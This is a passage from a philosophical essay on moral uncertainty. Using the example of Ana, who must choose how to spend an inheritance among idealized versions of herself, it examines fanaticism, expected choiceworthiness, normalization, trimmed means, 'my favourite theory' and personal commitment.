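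On Makins's approach, Ana should choose the Project over College only if her desire for the Project, supposing that she should heed the Stranger, is more than nine times as strong as her desire for College, supposing that she should heed one of the others. Few people would want something that strongly if they couldn't understand it. But this approach makes the choice depend on Ana's present desires, which idealization was meant to correct. If the present Ana is selfish, she might not care much about nursing even on the supposition that she should heed the Carer, and then the Carer would have little influence. Makins can accept this because his theory is about how to pursue the ends you have, and he allows that those ends may be open to moral criticism. An idealizing subjectivist can't accept it as easily, because they put what the right version wants above what Ana wants now. As a compromise,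 the present Ana could set one exchange rate for each version, leaving that version's own preferences as they are.

Constructivists about comparisons offer a more demanding account, on which no exchange rate exists independently of the person who is uncertain. The correct rate is the one that would result from ideal deliberation, governed by norms of good reasoning, about what that person ought to do given their uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law*, a student paper, Katzke argues that a constructivist can make sense of such comparisons and a moral realist can't. Katzke reasons that if moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, the only real scale of value is the true theory's, and a scale that stood above all the theories would just be the true theory. If moral truths depend on people's attitudes, those attitudes can also help settle how the theories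 compare.

Constructivism suits idealizing subjectivism because both make value depend on the person's attitudes. But for Ana, the ideal deliberation is itself an idealization. She might set a different rate between the Carer and the Scholar if she deliberated after years of nursing rather than years of study. She would then need to know which deliberation to trust, which is the kind of question she started with. She may be able to accept this for the Carer and the Scholar, since she understands them both and College wins at any rate between 0.31 and 5. For the Stranger, she has only a list of instructions, and rates of 1 and 1,000 fit it equally well.

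## How a version with extreme stakes can decide everything

If the Stranger's score of 1,000 is right, the Stranger decides what happens to the inheritance, even though Ana is 90% sure that she shouldn't heed her. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it lets a very improbable view settle a choice because the stakes are enormous according to that view.

### The thresholds

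Let p be Ana's credence in the Stranger and s the Stranger's score for the Project. The Carer and the Scholar divide the remaining credence in the ratio 5 to 4, as before. Both score College at 8, so College's expected score is 8 × (1 − p), and the Project's is p × s. The Project wins when p × s > 8 × (1 − p), or p > 8/(s + 8).

| Stranger's score for the Project | Credence above which the Project wins |
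|---|---|
| 72 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

The verdict in Ana's original case is less strange than it looks, because a credence of 10% isn't tiny. Offered a 90% chance of £8 or a 10% chance of £1,000, most people would take the second. The problem is that the same reasoning applies to much smaller credences if the stakes are high enough. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) states the general claim that however small a probability and however large a guaranteed good, some finite good is so large that the small chance of it is better than the guarantee.

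### Infinite stakes

MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has a 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and a 1% credence in an absolutist view on which nothing can justify a lie. A natural way to represent the absolutist view is to score the lie at minus infinity. The lie's expected score is then minus infinity however small Doug's credence in absolutism, so under MEC he should let ten people die.

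Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that we might simply accept such conclusions. MacAskill and colleagues answer that there is no conclusion to accept when the stakes are infinite. Doug should also have some credence that it is absolutely wrong not to save the ten, so telling the truth scores minus infinity too. Every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected score is undefined.

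Ross also suggested that nobody should have more than infinitesimal credence in such extreme views. MacAskill and colleagues find this overconfident. Someone with zero credence in absolutism is certain that no evidence could change their mind, but they would surely reconsider if all their intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection.

Their main reply is that the problem isn't special to moral uncertainty. Everyone should allow some chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven, so ordinary decision theory already needs a solution, and the best one will probably also be the best for moral uncertainty. They admit that no wholly satisfactory solution exists. The reply fits Ana's case when she doesn't know where her reflection would lead, because her uncertainty is then factual. But it only refers her to decision theory for a solution, and Baker (2024), who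 examines the proposed solutions in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that MEC can easily borrow any of them.

### Whether longer extrapolation makes it worse

The Stranger comes from a much longer extrapolation than the Carer or the Scholar, which may be why her stakes are extreme. Carlsmith's galaxy Joe, the version of him with a brain the size of a galaxy, warns him that preferring a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sets expected value calculations aside when he discusses this case. Suppose, though, that the puppies are worth 1 to every version except galaxy Joe, and that only galaxy Joe sees any value in his patterns of light. If the present Joe has a 1% credence in galaxy Joe, then under MEC he should give up the puppies if galaxy Joe values the patterns at more than 99.

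This suggests the conjecture that extrapolating further makes fanaticism worse, because the versions furthest from the present person are both the ones they trust least and the ones with the most at stake. Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation, so there is no direct evidence either way.

The conjecture is true only if stakes grow faster with distance than credence shrinks. Suppose each extra century of reflection halves Ana's credence in the resulting version. If it also triples the stakes, the product of the two, which determines the version's weight under MEC, grows by half every century. If it multiplies the stakes by only 1.5, the product falls by a quarter.

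Reflection would also have to make people care more intensely. Someone who understands more might well find larger things to care about. But Gloor thought that reflecting in seclusion could make ethics feel like a personal project, and a version of the person who saw ethics that way probably wouldn't accuse anyone of a terrible mistake.

Finally, the distant version's stakes have to be large on a scale that the nearer versions share. Galaxy Joe's grave warning shows which world he prefers, but it doesn't supply such a scale.

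Even without a trend, one distant version with extreme stakes can decide what MEC recommends, even if most of the others have low stakes. Suppose Ana divides her 10% equally among a hundred distant versions, each with a different favourite use for the money. Ninety-nine of them have 10 at stake and one has 100,000. That one version contributes 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 to its favourite, which easily beats College. This weaker claim is easier to believe than the conjecture, because it requires only that stakes vary a great deal among distant versions.

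### Accepting the result

Some philosophers think fanaticism is correct. In Wilkinson's main example, someone can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death, or on speculative research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. According to fanaticism, the research is the better choice, however small the chance. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd but doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

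The alternatives also have strange consequences. Suppose you could trade a guaranteed good for a 99% chance of something vastly better. That trade seems good. You could then accept a slightly smaller chance of something vastly better again, and so on. If each trade cuts your chance by 1%, then after a thousand trades it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) sets out the three possible responses. You can be reckless and accept every trade. You can be timid and refuse some trade that offers a vastly better prize at a slightly lower chance. Or you can deny that the last gamble is better than the first, even though each is better than the one before.

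Timidity can make choices depend on irrelevant facts. If value has a ceiling, an extra good adds less when the world is close to that ceiling. Whether a gamble is worthwhile could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson considers this a serious problem with rejecting fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies, based on the principle that things we can't change don't affect which option is best.

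*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that this principle leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters. In lottery W, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and two happy lives are created if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but with one life fewer in each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). W looks better than either, so by the principle, W here and W again in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there.

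We now toss one more coin. If it lands heads, X produces one life and Y produces twice W's number minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap numbers. X and Y still have the right chances, but together they always produce exactly twice W's number. The two combinations are therefore equally good, so the principle can't be right. Russell concludes only that "the consistent views that emerge are very strange", not that fanaticism is false.

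Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, recommends a position between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. Anti-fanatics hold that rationality requires people to refuse a small enough chance of any prize, however great. Tarsney proves that a fully general form of this view conflicts with three plausible assumptions: that preferences don't run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse than it is, and that a weak form of the rule to prefer options that are sure to turn out better is correct. But his argument for fanaticism needs more contentious premises. He therefore suggests that those who find fanaticism counterintuitive should allow people to have no settled preference in such cases. That would presumably leave Ana free to choose either College or the Project, but it wouldn't help her decide between them.

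These arguments mostly concern goods spread over many lives. Wilkinson chose such a case because one might think a single life can contain only a limited amount of value. A limit on the Stranger's stakes is plausible if Ana is asking how well her own life will go, but much less plausible if she is asking what she should value, because the Stranger may care about any number of things outside Ana's life.

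Accepting fanaticism would also change how Ana prepares for the decision. Baker points out that investigating high-stakes theories would become a top priority and would soon lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Similarly, Ana would have to search for versions even more extreme than the Stranger, because one credible candidate with stakes of a billion could matter more than everything she knows about the Carer and the Scholar.

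### Denying that the stakes are comparable

Ana may instead say that the figure of 1,000 is meaningless because the Stranger's points can't be compared with anyone else's. She can then normalize the scores, and the Project comes last whether she divides by the range or by the standard deviation.

Baker objects that normalization makes a decision insensitive to how much is at stake. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and in Dudeism, a religion that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put far more effort into helping others than into bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives both views equal weight. This is a good objection when someone has grounds for thinking that the stakes differ, but Ana has no such grounds in the Stranger's case.

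MacAskill and colleagues suggest a related reply for Doug. Perhaps absolutism only ranks options, putting every lie below every option that breaks no absolute rule, with no meaningful measure of how much worse a lie is. Doug could then use the Borda rule, which depends only on rankings, so absolutism could not outweigh everything else.

Their other suggestion keeps the infinite gap but questions how to put the two theories on a common scale. If the theories agree about the value of saving a life, a lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist view. If they instead agree about how bad a lie is, saving a life has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist view, enough to break ties between options that involve equally many lies. On the figures that MacAskill and colleagues use, Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism scaled in this second way is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism,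 or about 0.01%. They find the first scaling more plausible, but Doug could hardly be certain enough of it to give the second less credence than that.

This reply works by giving utilitarianism enormous stakes too. A finite example shows that the result can depend on whose scale we hold fixed. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that the Project matters a hundred times as much to the Stranger as Care does to the Carer, and a 50% chance that they matter equally. She also keeps the Carer's and the Scholar's points equal to each other.

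- If she holds the Stranger's scores fixed, each point from the other two is worth either 1 or 100, for an average of 50.5. College's total is 7.2 × 50.5 = 363.6, which beats the Project's 100.
- If she holds the other two versions' scores fixed, the Project is worth either 1,000 or 10 to the Stranger, for an average of 505. The Project's total is 0.1 × 505 = 50.5, which beats College's 7.2.

Ana's beliefs about the ratio are the same in both calculations, so her uncertainty about it can't keep the Stranger from deciding her choice unless she has a reason to hold one scale fixed rather than the other. Carr's method had the same problem when Ana compared a year of nursing with a year of scholarship.

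### Capping the scores

A person could also keep the common scale and limit how much any score can count. Baker considers replacing each score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Small scores hardly change (8 becomes 7.98), but no score can exceed 100.

This cap is too high to change the result for Ana. The Stranger's 1,000 becomes almost exactly 100, so the Project gets 0.1 × 100 = 10 and College gets 0.9 × 7.98 = 7.2. If she replaces both 100s in the formula with 50, the Project gets 5 and College gets 7.1. College wins only if the cap is below about 72, so Ana could easily choose whichever cap produced the answer she already wanted.

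A cap can also hide differences that ought to matter. In one of Baker's cases, someone has a 49% credence in a theory on which one option is worth 100,000 and a 51% credence in a theory on which the alternative is worth 10,000. The first option seems clearly right. But the cap reduces both values to 100, so the second option wins with an expected value of 51 against 49.

We also can't assume that the correct moral theory has a built-in cap. On some forms of utilitarianism, each additional happy person adds as much value as the last, without limit. We could instead treat the cap as caution about risk, but Baker points out that a person might be unsure whether such caution is appropriate, and so be uncertain between MEC and the capped rule. When the stakes are infinite, following MEC seems infinitely important according to MEC but only slightly important according to the capped rule, so fanaticism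 could return in the choice between decision rules. Baker mentions one possible escape, that people should follow the correct decision rule whether or not they know which it is.

### Trimming the scores

Statisticians often discard extreme values before taking an average. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to moral theories. In their example, a firefighting robot has time for only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is a 50% chance they have already escaped.

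| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology (absolute duties) | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The left room averages −100.99 and the right room −11.98, so under MEC the robot goes right, even though 99% of its credence is in a theory that favours the left.

Szabo and colleagues use this kind of case to define fanaticism formally. A group of theories is dominant if the overall ranking of the options is the one this group alone would give, and the remaining theories alone would give a different one. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we could add a dominant group of theories with a total credence of at most k. The definition requires this to be possible in every case because a theory with little credence can reasonably break a tie.

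They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5. The proof uses the same idea as Ana's thresholds. The added theory will outweigh all the others, whatever its credence, if the gaps between its scores are large enough.

One of their alternatives is the trimmed mean. For each option, it orders the theories from lowest score to highest, removes theories from each end as long as the credence removed from that end doesn't exceed k, and adds up the remaining scores weighted by credence. If Ana sets k at 0.1, the trimmed mean removes the Stranger's score of 1,000 for the Project, so the Project scores 0. College loses only the Stranger's 0, so it keeps its 7.2 and wins.

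The trimmed mean avoids fanaticism only for credences up to k. If Ana's credence in the Stranger rose from 0.1 to 0.11, trimming would no longer remove the Stranger, and the Project's score would jump from 0 to 110. It is hard to see why one percentage point should matter so much.

The other alternative is to choose the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is never fanatical. College's median is 8. Care's is 5, halfway between 0 and 10, because Ana's credence is split evenly between those two scores. The Project and Library both have a median of 0. But if Ana's credence in the Carer rose to 0.51, Care's median would become 10 and she should choose Care. Once a version has more than half the credence, the stakes for the others make no difference. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback and suggest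 moderate trimming as a compromise.

Trimming also removes extreme scores that serve as warnings. If the Stranger scored College at −1,000 because she could see that it would end horribly, a trimmed mean with k = 0.1 would exclude her score.

### Trusting a version less when it claims more

Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who promises someone an astronomical reward for handing over their wallet. A natural response is that the more he promises, the less likely he is to deliver. Ana could treat the Stranger the same way. To keep College ahead, her credence in the Stranger must stay below 8/(s + 8), so whenever the claimed stake s grows tenfold, this limit falls to roughly a tenth of its previous value.

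Even that isn't enough if there are many such versions. Suppose Ana spreads her 10% over a series of Strangers who all want the Project. She gives 0.09 to one with a stake of 10, 0.009 to one with a stake of 100, 0.0009 to one with a stake of 1,000, and so on. Each contributes 0.9 to the Project's total, so the first nine contribute 8.1 and outweigh College's 7.2. Her credence therefore has to fall faster than the stakes rise.

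Baker doubts that anyone could justify such a fall for moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues hold that for any theory, there is another that differs only in that everything matters k times as much. Baker argues that the usual reasons for preferring one theory to another don't favor either of these, because they give the same verdicts for the same reasons and are equally simple. The mugger's story, by contrast, fits badly with what we know about the world.

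Some decision theorists would let people ignore possibilities they know to be false, even if their credence in them isn't quite zero. But Baker argues that we don't know that every high-stakes theory is false, because knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who rejects a theory only because its stakes reach some limit could easily have rejected a theory with stakes just below the limit, and that one might have been true.

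Ana has a further reason for doubt, because her credence in a version partly reflects her trust in the process that produced it. If a version insists fiercely on something that nobody else can see the point of, the process may have gone wrong. Similarly, the altruist might distrust reading the egoist novel because it is predicted to convert her. This is a good reason for Ana to trust the Stranger less, but not for her credence to fall at exactly the rate needed to save College. And if the Stranger has discovered something immensely valuable, the policy makes Ana less likely to listen precisely because it is so valuable.

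### Letting distant versions forbid more easily than they command

Yudkowsky thought that a distant self's love of cheesecake was a better reason to protect existing cheesecakes than to make more. He was applying a general rule that an AI acting on extrapolated wishes should require less agreement and predictability to keep the world out of a narrow range of futures than to steer the world into one.

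Ana could apply this rule by multiplying the Stranger's positive scores by 0.01, say, and negative scores by 0.5. The Project's total then falls from 100 to 1, and College wins. But if the Stranger scored College at −1,000 and everything else at 0, the −1,000 would count as −500, College's total would be 7.2 − 50 = −42.8, and Ana should choose Care.

This makes some sense. If a passer-by tells you not to drink from a well, you can follow the advice without knowing what is wrong with the water, and you can usually drink later if the warning was mistaken. Spending your savings on something you can't understand because someone told you to is harder to justify and harder to undo.

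However, the rule does not prevent fanaticism about prohibitions. If four distant versions were each horrified by a different one of Ana's options and gave it an enormous negative score, the rule would pick the option whose opponent objected least. The Carer's and the Scholar's views would have almost no effect on the choice.

The line between forbidding and commanding is also unclear. Scores of 1,000 for the Project and 0 for everything else represent the same preferences as 0 for the Project and −1,000 for everything else, yet the Stranger commands the Project under the first set of scores and forbids the alternatives under the second. Yudkowsky's point about narrow ranges helps, because forbidding three options out of four isn't narrow and should probably count as a command. But when there are only two options, forbidding one is the same as commanding the other. The cheesecakes that already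 exist provide a natural baseline in the cheesecake case, but Ana's case has no such baseline because her money hasn't gone anywhere yet.

As another safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed that when an extrapolation contains too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. Then, if the whole attempt fails, it fails visibly and safely. This makes sense for a machine whose makers can wait. A person could similarly postpone the decision and keep the options open, but Ana has to commit the money before she finds out who she will become.

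### A version that can compare almost nothing

Even a version that doesn't claim high stakes can disrupt Ana's decision if it regards most of the options as incomparable. Mild incomparability is common. Someone might think that being an excellent clarinettist is neither better nor worse than being an excellent philosopher, nor exactly as good, but still prefer being an outstanding clarinettist to being a mediocre philosopher. More radical views allow almost no trade-offs between different kinds of value.

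MEC requires numbers, and a view like this leaves some out. MacAskill and colleagues consider filling in the missing numbers in every way that respects the comparisons the view does make. One option then ranks above another only if its expected score is higher whichever way we fill them in. This works well enough when incomparability is mild, but a radical view can leave nearly every pair of options unranked.

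MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism. Her remaining 0.01% credence is in a view on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. One way to fill in the missing comparisons gives preventing the headache a score of a trillion and saving the lives a score of 1. Preventing the headache then has the higher expected score, so she can't rank saving the lives above it. MacAskill and colleagues call this problem infectious incomparability.

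They respond by normalizing each set of filled-in scores before averaging. When so few of a view's own values can be compared with each other, they see no reason to assume that its scores share a scale with another theory's. Once both sets of scores have the same variance, a view with a credence of 0.01% can't outweigh one with 99.99%, and saving the lives ranks first however the scores are filled in.

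This treatment may discard real agreement between theories. Two theories might value pleasure in the same way, although one also values beauty and holds that beauty and pleasure can't be compared. It seems wrong to treat these theories as having nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues aren't fully convinced of this, but they offer an alternative that normalizes pleasure and beauty against each other within the theory that values both, so that the two theories can still agree about pleasure.

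Suppose Ana's reflection might also lead to a fourth version, who thinks that no two of the four uses of the money can be compared. Ana gives her a credence of 1% and reduces her credences in the other three in proportion. With range normalization, College previously led Care by 0.72 to 0.5. The first three versions now contribute a lead of 0.99 × 0.22, or about 0.218. Whatever scores we assign to the fourth version, they can change that lead by at most 0.01, so College still comes first. If Ana's credence in the fourth version were above 0.22/1.22, or about 18%, some assignments would put Care ahead and others would put College ahead, so Ana could no longer rank the two.

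## Following the single most probable version

Ana could stop the Stranger from deciding everything by acting only on the version in which she has the most credence. This rule is known as "my favourite theory". Her credence is highest in the Carer, at 0.5, so under this rule she should choose Care, the option the Carer likes best.

A related rule, called "my favourite option", compares options instead of versions. A person who follows it picks the option most likely to be permissible, which for Ana means the one most likely to be the right version's first choice. The probability of being that first choice is 0.5 for Care, 0.4 for Library, 0.1 for the Project and 0 for College, so she should again choose Care.

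The two rules can disagree. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is ordering dinner and doesn't know which animals matter morally. She has a credence of 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare and permits only the pork pie. She has 0.3 in a view that also counts pigs and permits only linguine with clams, 0.1 in a view that counts clams too and permits only lentil curry, and 0.2 in a view that forbids only pork. Under my favourite theory she should order the pie. Under my favourite option she should order the linguine, because views with a combined credence of 0.5 permit it.

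### The appeal of following one version

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already handle moral uncertainty this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly, without being certain they have picked the right theory.

Ana would not need an exchange rate between her versions' points. She would choose Care whether the Stranger scored the Project at 1 or at a billion, and she could do so even if the other versions gave no scores.

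She would also act on one coherent set of values. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman emphasized this in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), arguing that the rule is immune to value pumps. A value pump is a series of trades that each look right at the time but leave someone back where they started and poorer. With the three theories whose rankings produced a cycle under normalization, someone who follows my favourite option would pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A. Someone who follows my favourite theory would trade up to C, which the most probable of the three ranks first, and stop. If the favourite theory itself has cyclic preferences, the rule inherits them, but the fault then lies in the theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that whether anyone should make all the trades in such a cycle depends on whether they should look ahead and choose the best sequence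 as a whole.

Gustafsson and Torpman also had to deal with ties. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, John is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. A rule that lets him act on either would permit him to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule forbids him to act on whichever of the tied views he has violated most recently, so in practice he must stay with the view he started with. When the favourite theory ranks options equally, the person follows the next most probable theory in choosing between them. If the Stranger were Ana's favourite and the Project fell through, for example, the Carer would choose among the other three uses. These additions work, but they make the rule less simple.

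### Counting versions

Suppose Ana realizes that the Carer is really two versions, one drawn to nursing the dying and the other to nursing children. The two agree on the score of each of the four options, and she has a credence of 0.25 in each version. The Scholar, at 0.4, is now the most probable version, so if she follows that version she should choose Library, although she has learned nothing new about whom to listen to. My favourite option is unaffected, because Care still has a 0.5 chance of being the right version's first choice.

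Newberry and Ord give a more extreme case. Someone has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism, but divides the 0.9 equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism. Each variety gets 0.09, so egoism is the favourite. Similarly, if Ana divided the Carer and the Scholar into ten versions in total, at 0.09 each, the Stranger would be her favourite at 0.1, and under My Favourite Theory she should choose the Project. The theory protects her from improbable versions' large numbers, but an improbable version can still win if its rivals are divided finely enough.

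Ana can tell several Carers apart because she understands what carers want, but she counts only one Stranger because all she has is a list of instructions. Perversely, the better she understands a version, the more likely she is to split it into several and stop following it.

The rule therefore needs a way to count versions. Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as one if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Ana were only ever going to consult her versions about the inheritance, the two Carers would count as one and she could keep choosing Care. But she will probably consult them again. If there is any chance she will one day have to choose between a hospice and a children's ward, the Carers count as two, and she should endow a library because the Carers disagree about a different decision.

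MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has a credence of 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions, and 2% in utilitarianism. She has to choose between a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, but under the rule she must follow utilitarianism and choose the unequal one.

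Gustafsson rejects this objection even in his later paper. He argues that it must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is my favourite option, which is open to value pumps. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a correct way to count theories, and my favourite theory can adopt it. He adds that a rule's bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as an exact weighting for the worse off, may be justified, since arbitrariness is a fault in a theory.

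The reply about counting is fair, but defenders of the rule still have to explain which views to group together. The reply about arbitrariness doesn't apply to idealized versions. We may well trust a moral theory less if it contains an unexplained number, but an idealized version of a person is a whole character, and every character has some exact degree of fondness for children or old books that nobody can justify.

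### Versions on a continuum

Two extrapolations might differ by a single conversation. If small differences in the process lead to small differences in the result, Ana may have a continuous range of versions, each with tiny or zero credence.

Ana could look for the point where her credence is most concentrated. Let r be the number of years of scholarship that a version considers as valuable as one year of nursing. Suppose her credences in the natural logarithm of r form a bell curve centred on 0, with a variance of 0.69. She is then equally confident that nursing matters more and that scholarship matters more. Her credence is densest at r = 1/2, which belongs to a version who values scholarship twice as highly as nursing. But she could equally have asked how many years of nursing are worth one year of scholarship. Her credence on that scale is also densest at 1/2, which now belongs to a version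 who values nursing twice as highly as scholarship. The peak moves because changing the scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others, although her beliefs haven't changed.

Grouping similar versions brings back the same problem in another form. Suppose Ana divides a probability of 0.9 equally among nine versions of herself. They range in equal steps from the Carer to the Scholar, and their scores are mixtures of those two versions' scores. The middle version, for instance, scores Care and Library at 5 each and College at 8. Ana sorts the nine into three groups of neighbours, finds the largest group, and chooses the option with the highest average score in that group.

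| Group sizes, starting from the Carer's end | Largest group | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | The four closest to the Carer | Care |
| 2, 3, 4 | The four closest to the Scholar | Library |
| 2, 5, 2 | The five in the middle | College |

She could avoid choosing the boundaries if she grouped versions by their first choice. Five of the nine versions put College first, and their probabilities sum to 0.5, so College wins. But this is the same as following the "my favourite option" rule, so it is vulnerable to the same value pumps.

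Christian Tarsney has proposed a less arbitrary way to group theories. A person groups together all the theories whose content makes their scores comparable, averages within each group as MEC does, and follows the group with the highest total credence. This works well for Ana's original three versions if the Carer and the Scholar share a scale and the Stranger doesn't. The Carer and the Scholar then form a group with a credence of 0.9, College has the highest average within it, and the Stranger's 1,000 has no influence. The two halves of a divided Carer would also stay in the same group, since it would be odd for two versions who agree about almost everything to have no common scale.

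MacAskill and colleagues object that if Tracy's prioritarian views can't be compared with one another, utilitarianism still determines the choice, even at 2% probability. Ana's case has a different weakness: the answer depends entirely on which comparisons she accepts. If the Carer and the Scholar don't share a scale, the rule again selects Care. If the Stranger shares their scale and really scores the Project at 1,000, all three versions form one group and the rule selects the Project. Tarsney's proposal may be the best form of the rule, but it gives up the independence from common scales that made the rule attractive.

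### Ignoring the stakes

If Ana chose College instead of Care, the Carer's score would fall from 10 to 8 and the Scholar's would rise from 0 to 8. Neither rule takes this into account. With only her original three versions, neither rule could select College, because none of them ranks it first.

MacAskill and colleagues think that any rule that always picks some theory's first choice must be wrong. In one of their cases, which concerns a person's own good, Rebecca thinks a good life is equally likely to consist in pleasure or in self-realization. She can choose a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with nearly all the pleasure of the first (one less cocktail on the beach) and nearly all the self-realization of the second (one less morning of contemplation). It seems clear that she should take the middle path, even if she leans slightly towards pleasure.

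Gustafsson and Torpman reply that such objections assume we can compare what is at stake on different theories, when theories typically don't include any rate of exchange. Without one, we can't say that the Scholar's gain of 8 is larger than the Carer's loss of 2. This position is consistent, but hard to accept in Rebecca's case. Hardly anyone would hesitate to give up one cocktail for a lifetime of self-realization, even though the philosopher James Hudson gave pleasure and self-realization as examples of goods that obviously can't be compared. Ana doesn't need a precise rate either, because College beats Care across a wide range of rates.

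### Gustafsson's second thoughts

In 2022 Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of an objection that doesn't require comparisons between theories. The objection also applies to Ana's options. Suppose, setting the Stranger aside, that Ana has a credence of 0.5 in each of the other two versions, the Carer and the Scholar. She knows that some old letters will soon arrive and raise her credence in one version to 0.6 and lower her credence in the other to 0.4, but she can't predict which. If she follows the more probable version, she will choose Care when the letters support the Carer and Library when they support the Scholar.

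Suppose she should in fact heed the Carer. The probability that the letters support the Carer is then (0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, so her plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The calculation for the Scholar is the same.

| Plan | If she should heed the Carer | If she should heed the Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite once the letters arrive | 6 | 6 |
| Choose College whatever the letters show | 8 | 8 |

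Whichever version is right, she can expect to do worse by following her favourite. Each column uses only one version's scores, so she can't defend the plan by denying that the versions share a scale. The argument depends on the evidence being fairly weak. If the letters were going to raise one version's probability to 0.85, following the favourite would have an expected score of 8.5, and the objection would no longer apply.

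Because Gustafsson's argument uses choices between two options, it also applies to My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and, if a person rescales for each decision, range and variance normalization. With only two options and two opposed theories, all of these rules favour the more probable theory. MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, because a plan's overall expected score is then a weighted sum of its scores in the two columns, and a plan that is worse in both can't come out ahead.

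Ana could try to avoid this by settling on a plan before the letters arrive and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then be ignoring moral evidence, and that nothing gives the earlier moment special authority over the later one. He still thinks exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, but he concludes that MEC may be the best rule available, because keeping an arbitrary rate fixed at least prevents plans that are worse on every theory. The alternative he mentions is that rational people must be certain of a single moral theory, though he admits this doesn't tell anyone which theory to be certain of.

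### Committing to one version

Ana may have a different reason to act on a single version. If no procedure for idealizing her has authority, as Carlsmith's arguments suggest, no version is already the right one. She can still decide to live by the Carer's values, and so make them hers. Carlsmith thinks people have to make choices of this kind. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only one more fact for him to respond to. Gloor similarly describes people who know that several moral outlooks are defensible and have still made one of them their own, much as Gloor's athlete settled on the marathon.

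Committing herself to nursing can look just like following the most probable version, since both may lead Ana to choose Care. But suppose the letters lowered her credence in the Carer to 0.4 and raised her credence in the Scholar to 0.5. My favourite theory would then require her to switch to Library, whereas if she has committed herself to nursing, she can accept that guilt led her to it and carry on. She could also have committed herself to scholarship from the start, even if most of her possible reflections would have led to the Carer.

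Most objections to "my favourite theory" don't apply to a commitment. Ana doesn't have to decide whether there are one, two or ten Carers, because she isn't looking for the largest share of credence. She can also leave the choice between hospices and children's wards until it comes up. Adopting one outlook out of a thousand isn't reckless either, because she isn't betting on a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

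The complaint about stakes is also much weaker. Choosing College protected Ana against following the wrong version, and she doesn't need that protection if no version is wrong. If she cares about both nursing and scholarship, she should commit to the values of a version between the Carer and the Scholar, and College could be that version's first choice. Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply either, because it compares what Ana can expect if the Carer is right with what she can expect if the Scholar is right. His complaint that a fixed plan ignores moral evidence fails for the same reason. He could still ask why a decision she made at thirty should bind her at sixty, and the best answer may be that it binds her only while she still endorses it.

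A commitment also rules out the Stranger, with no need for a cap or trimming. Ana could defer to the Stranger by carrying out the list of instructions, but she can't adopt values she doesn't understand.

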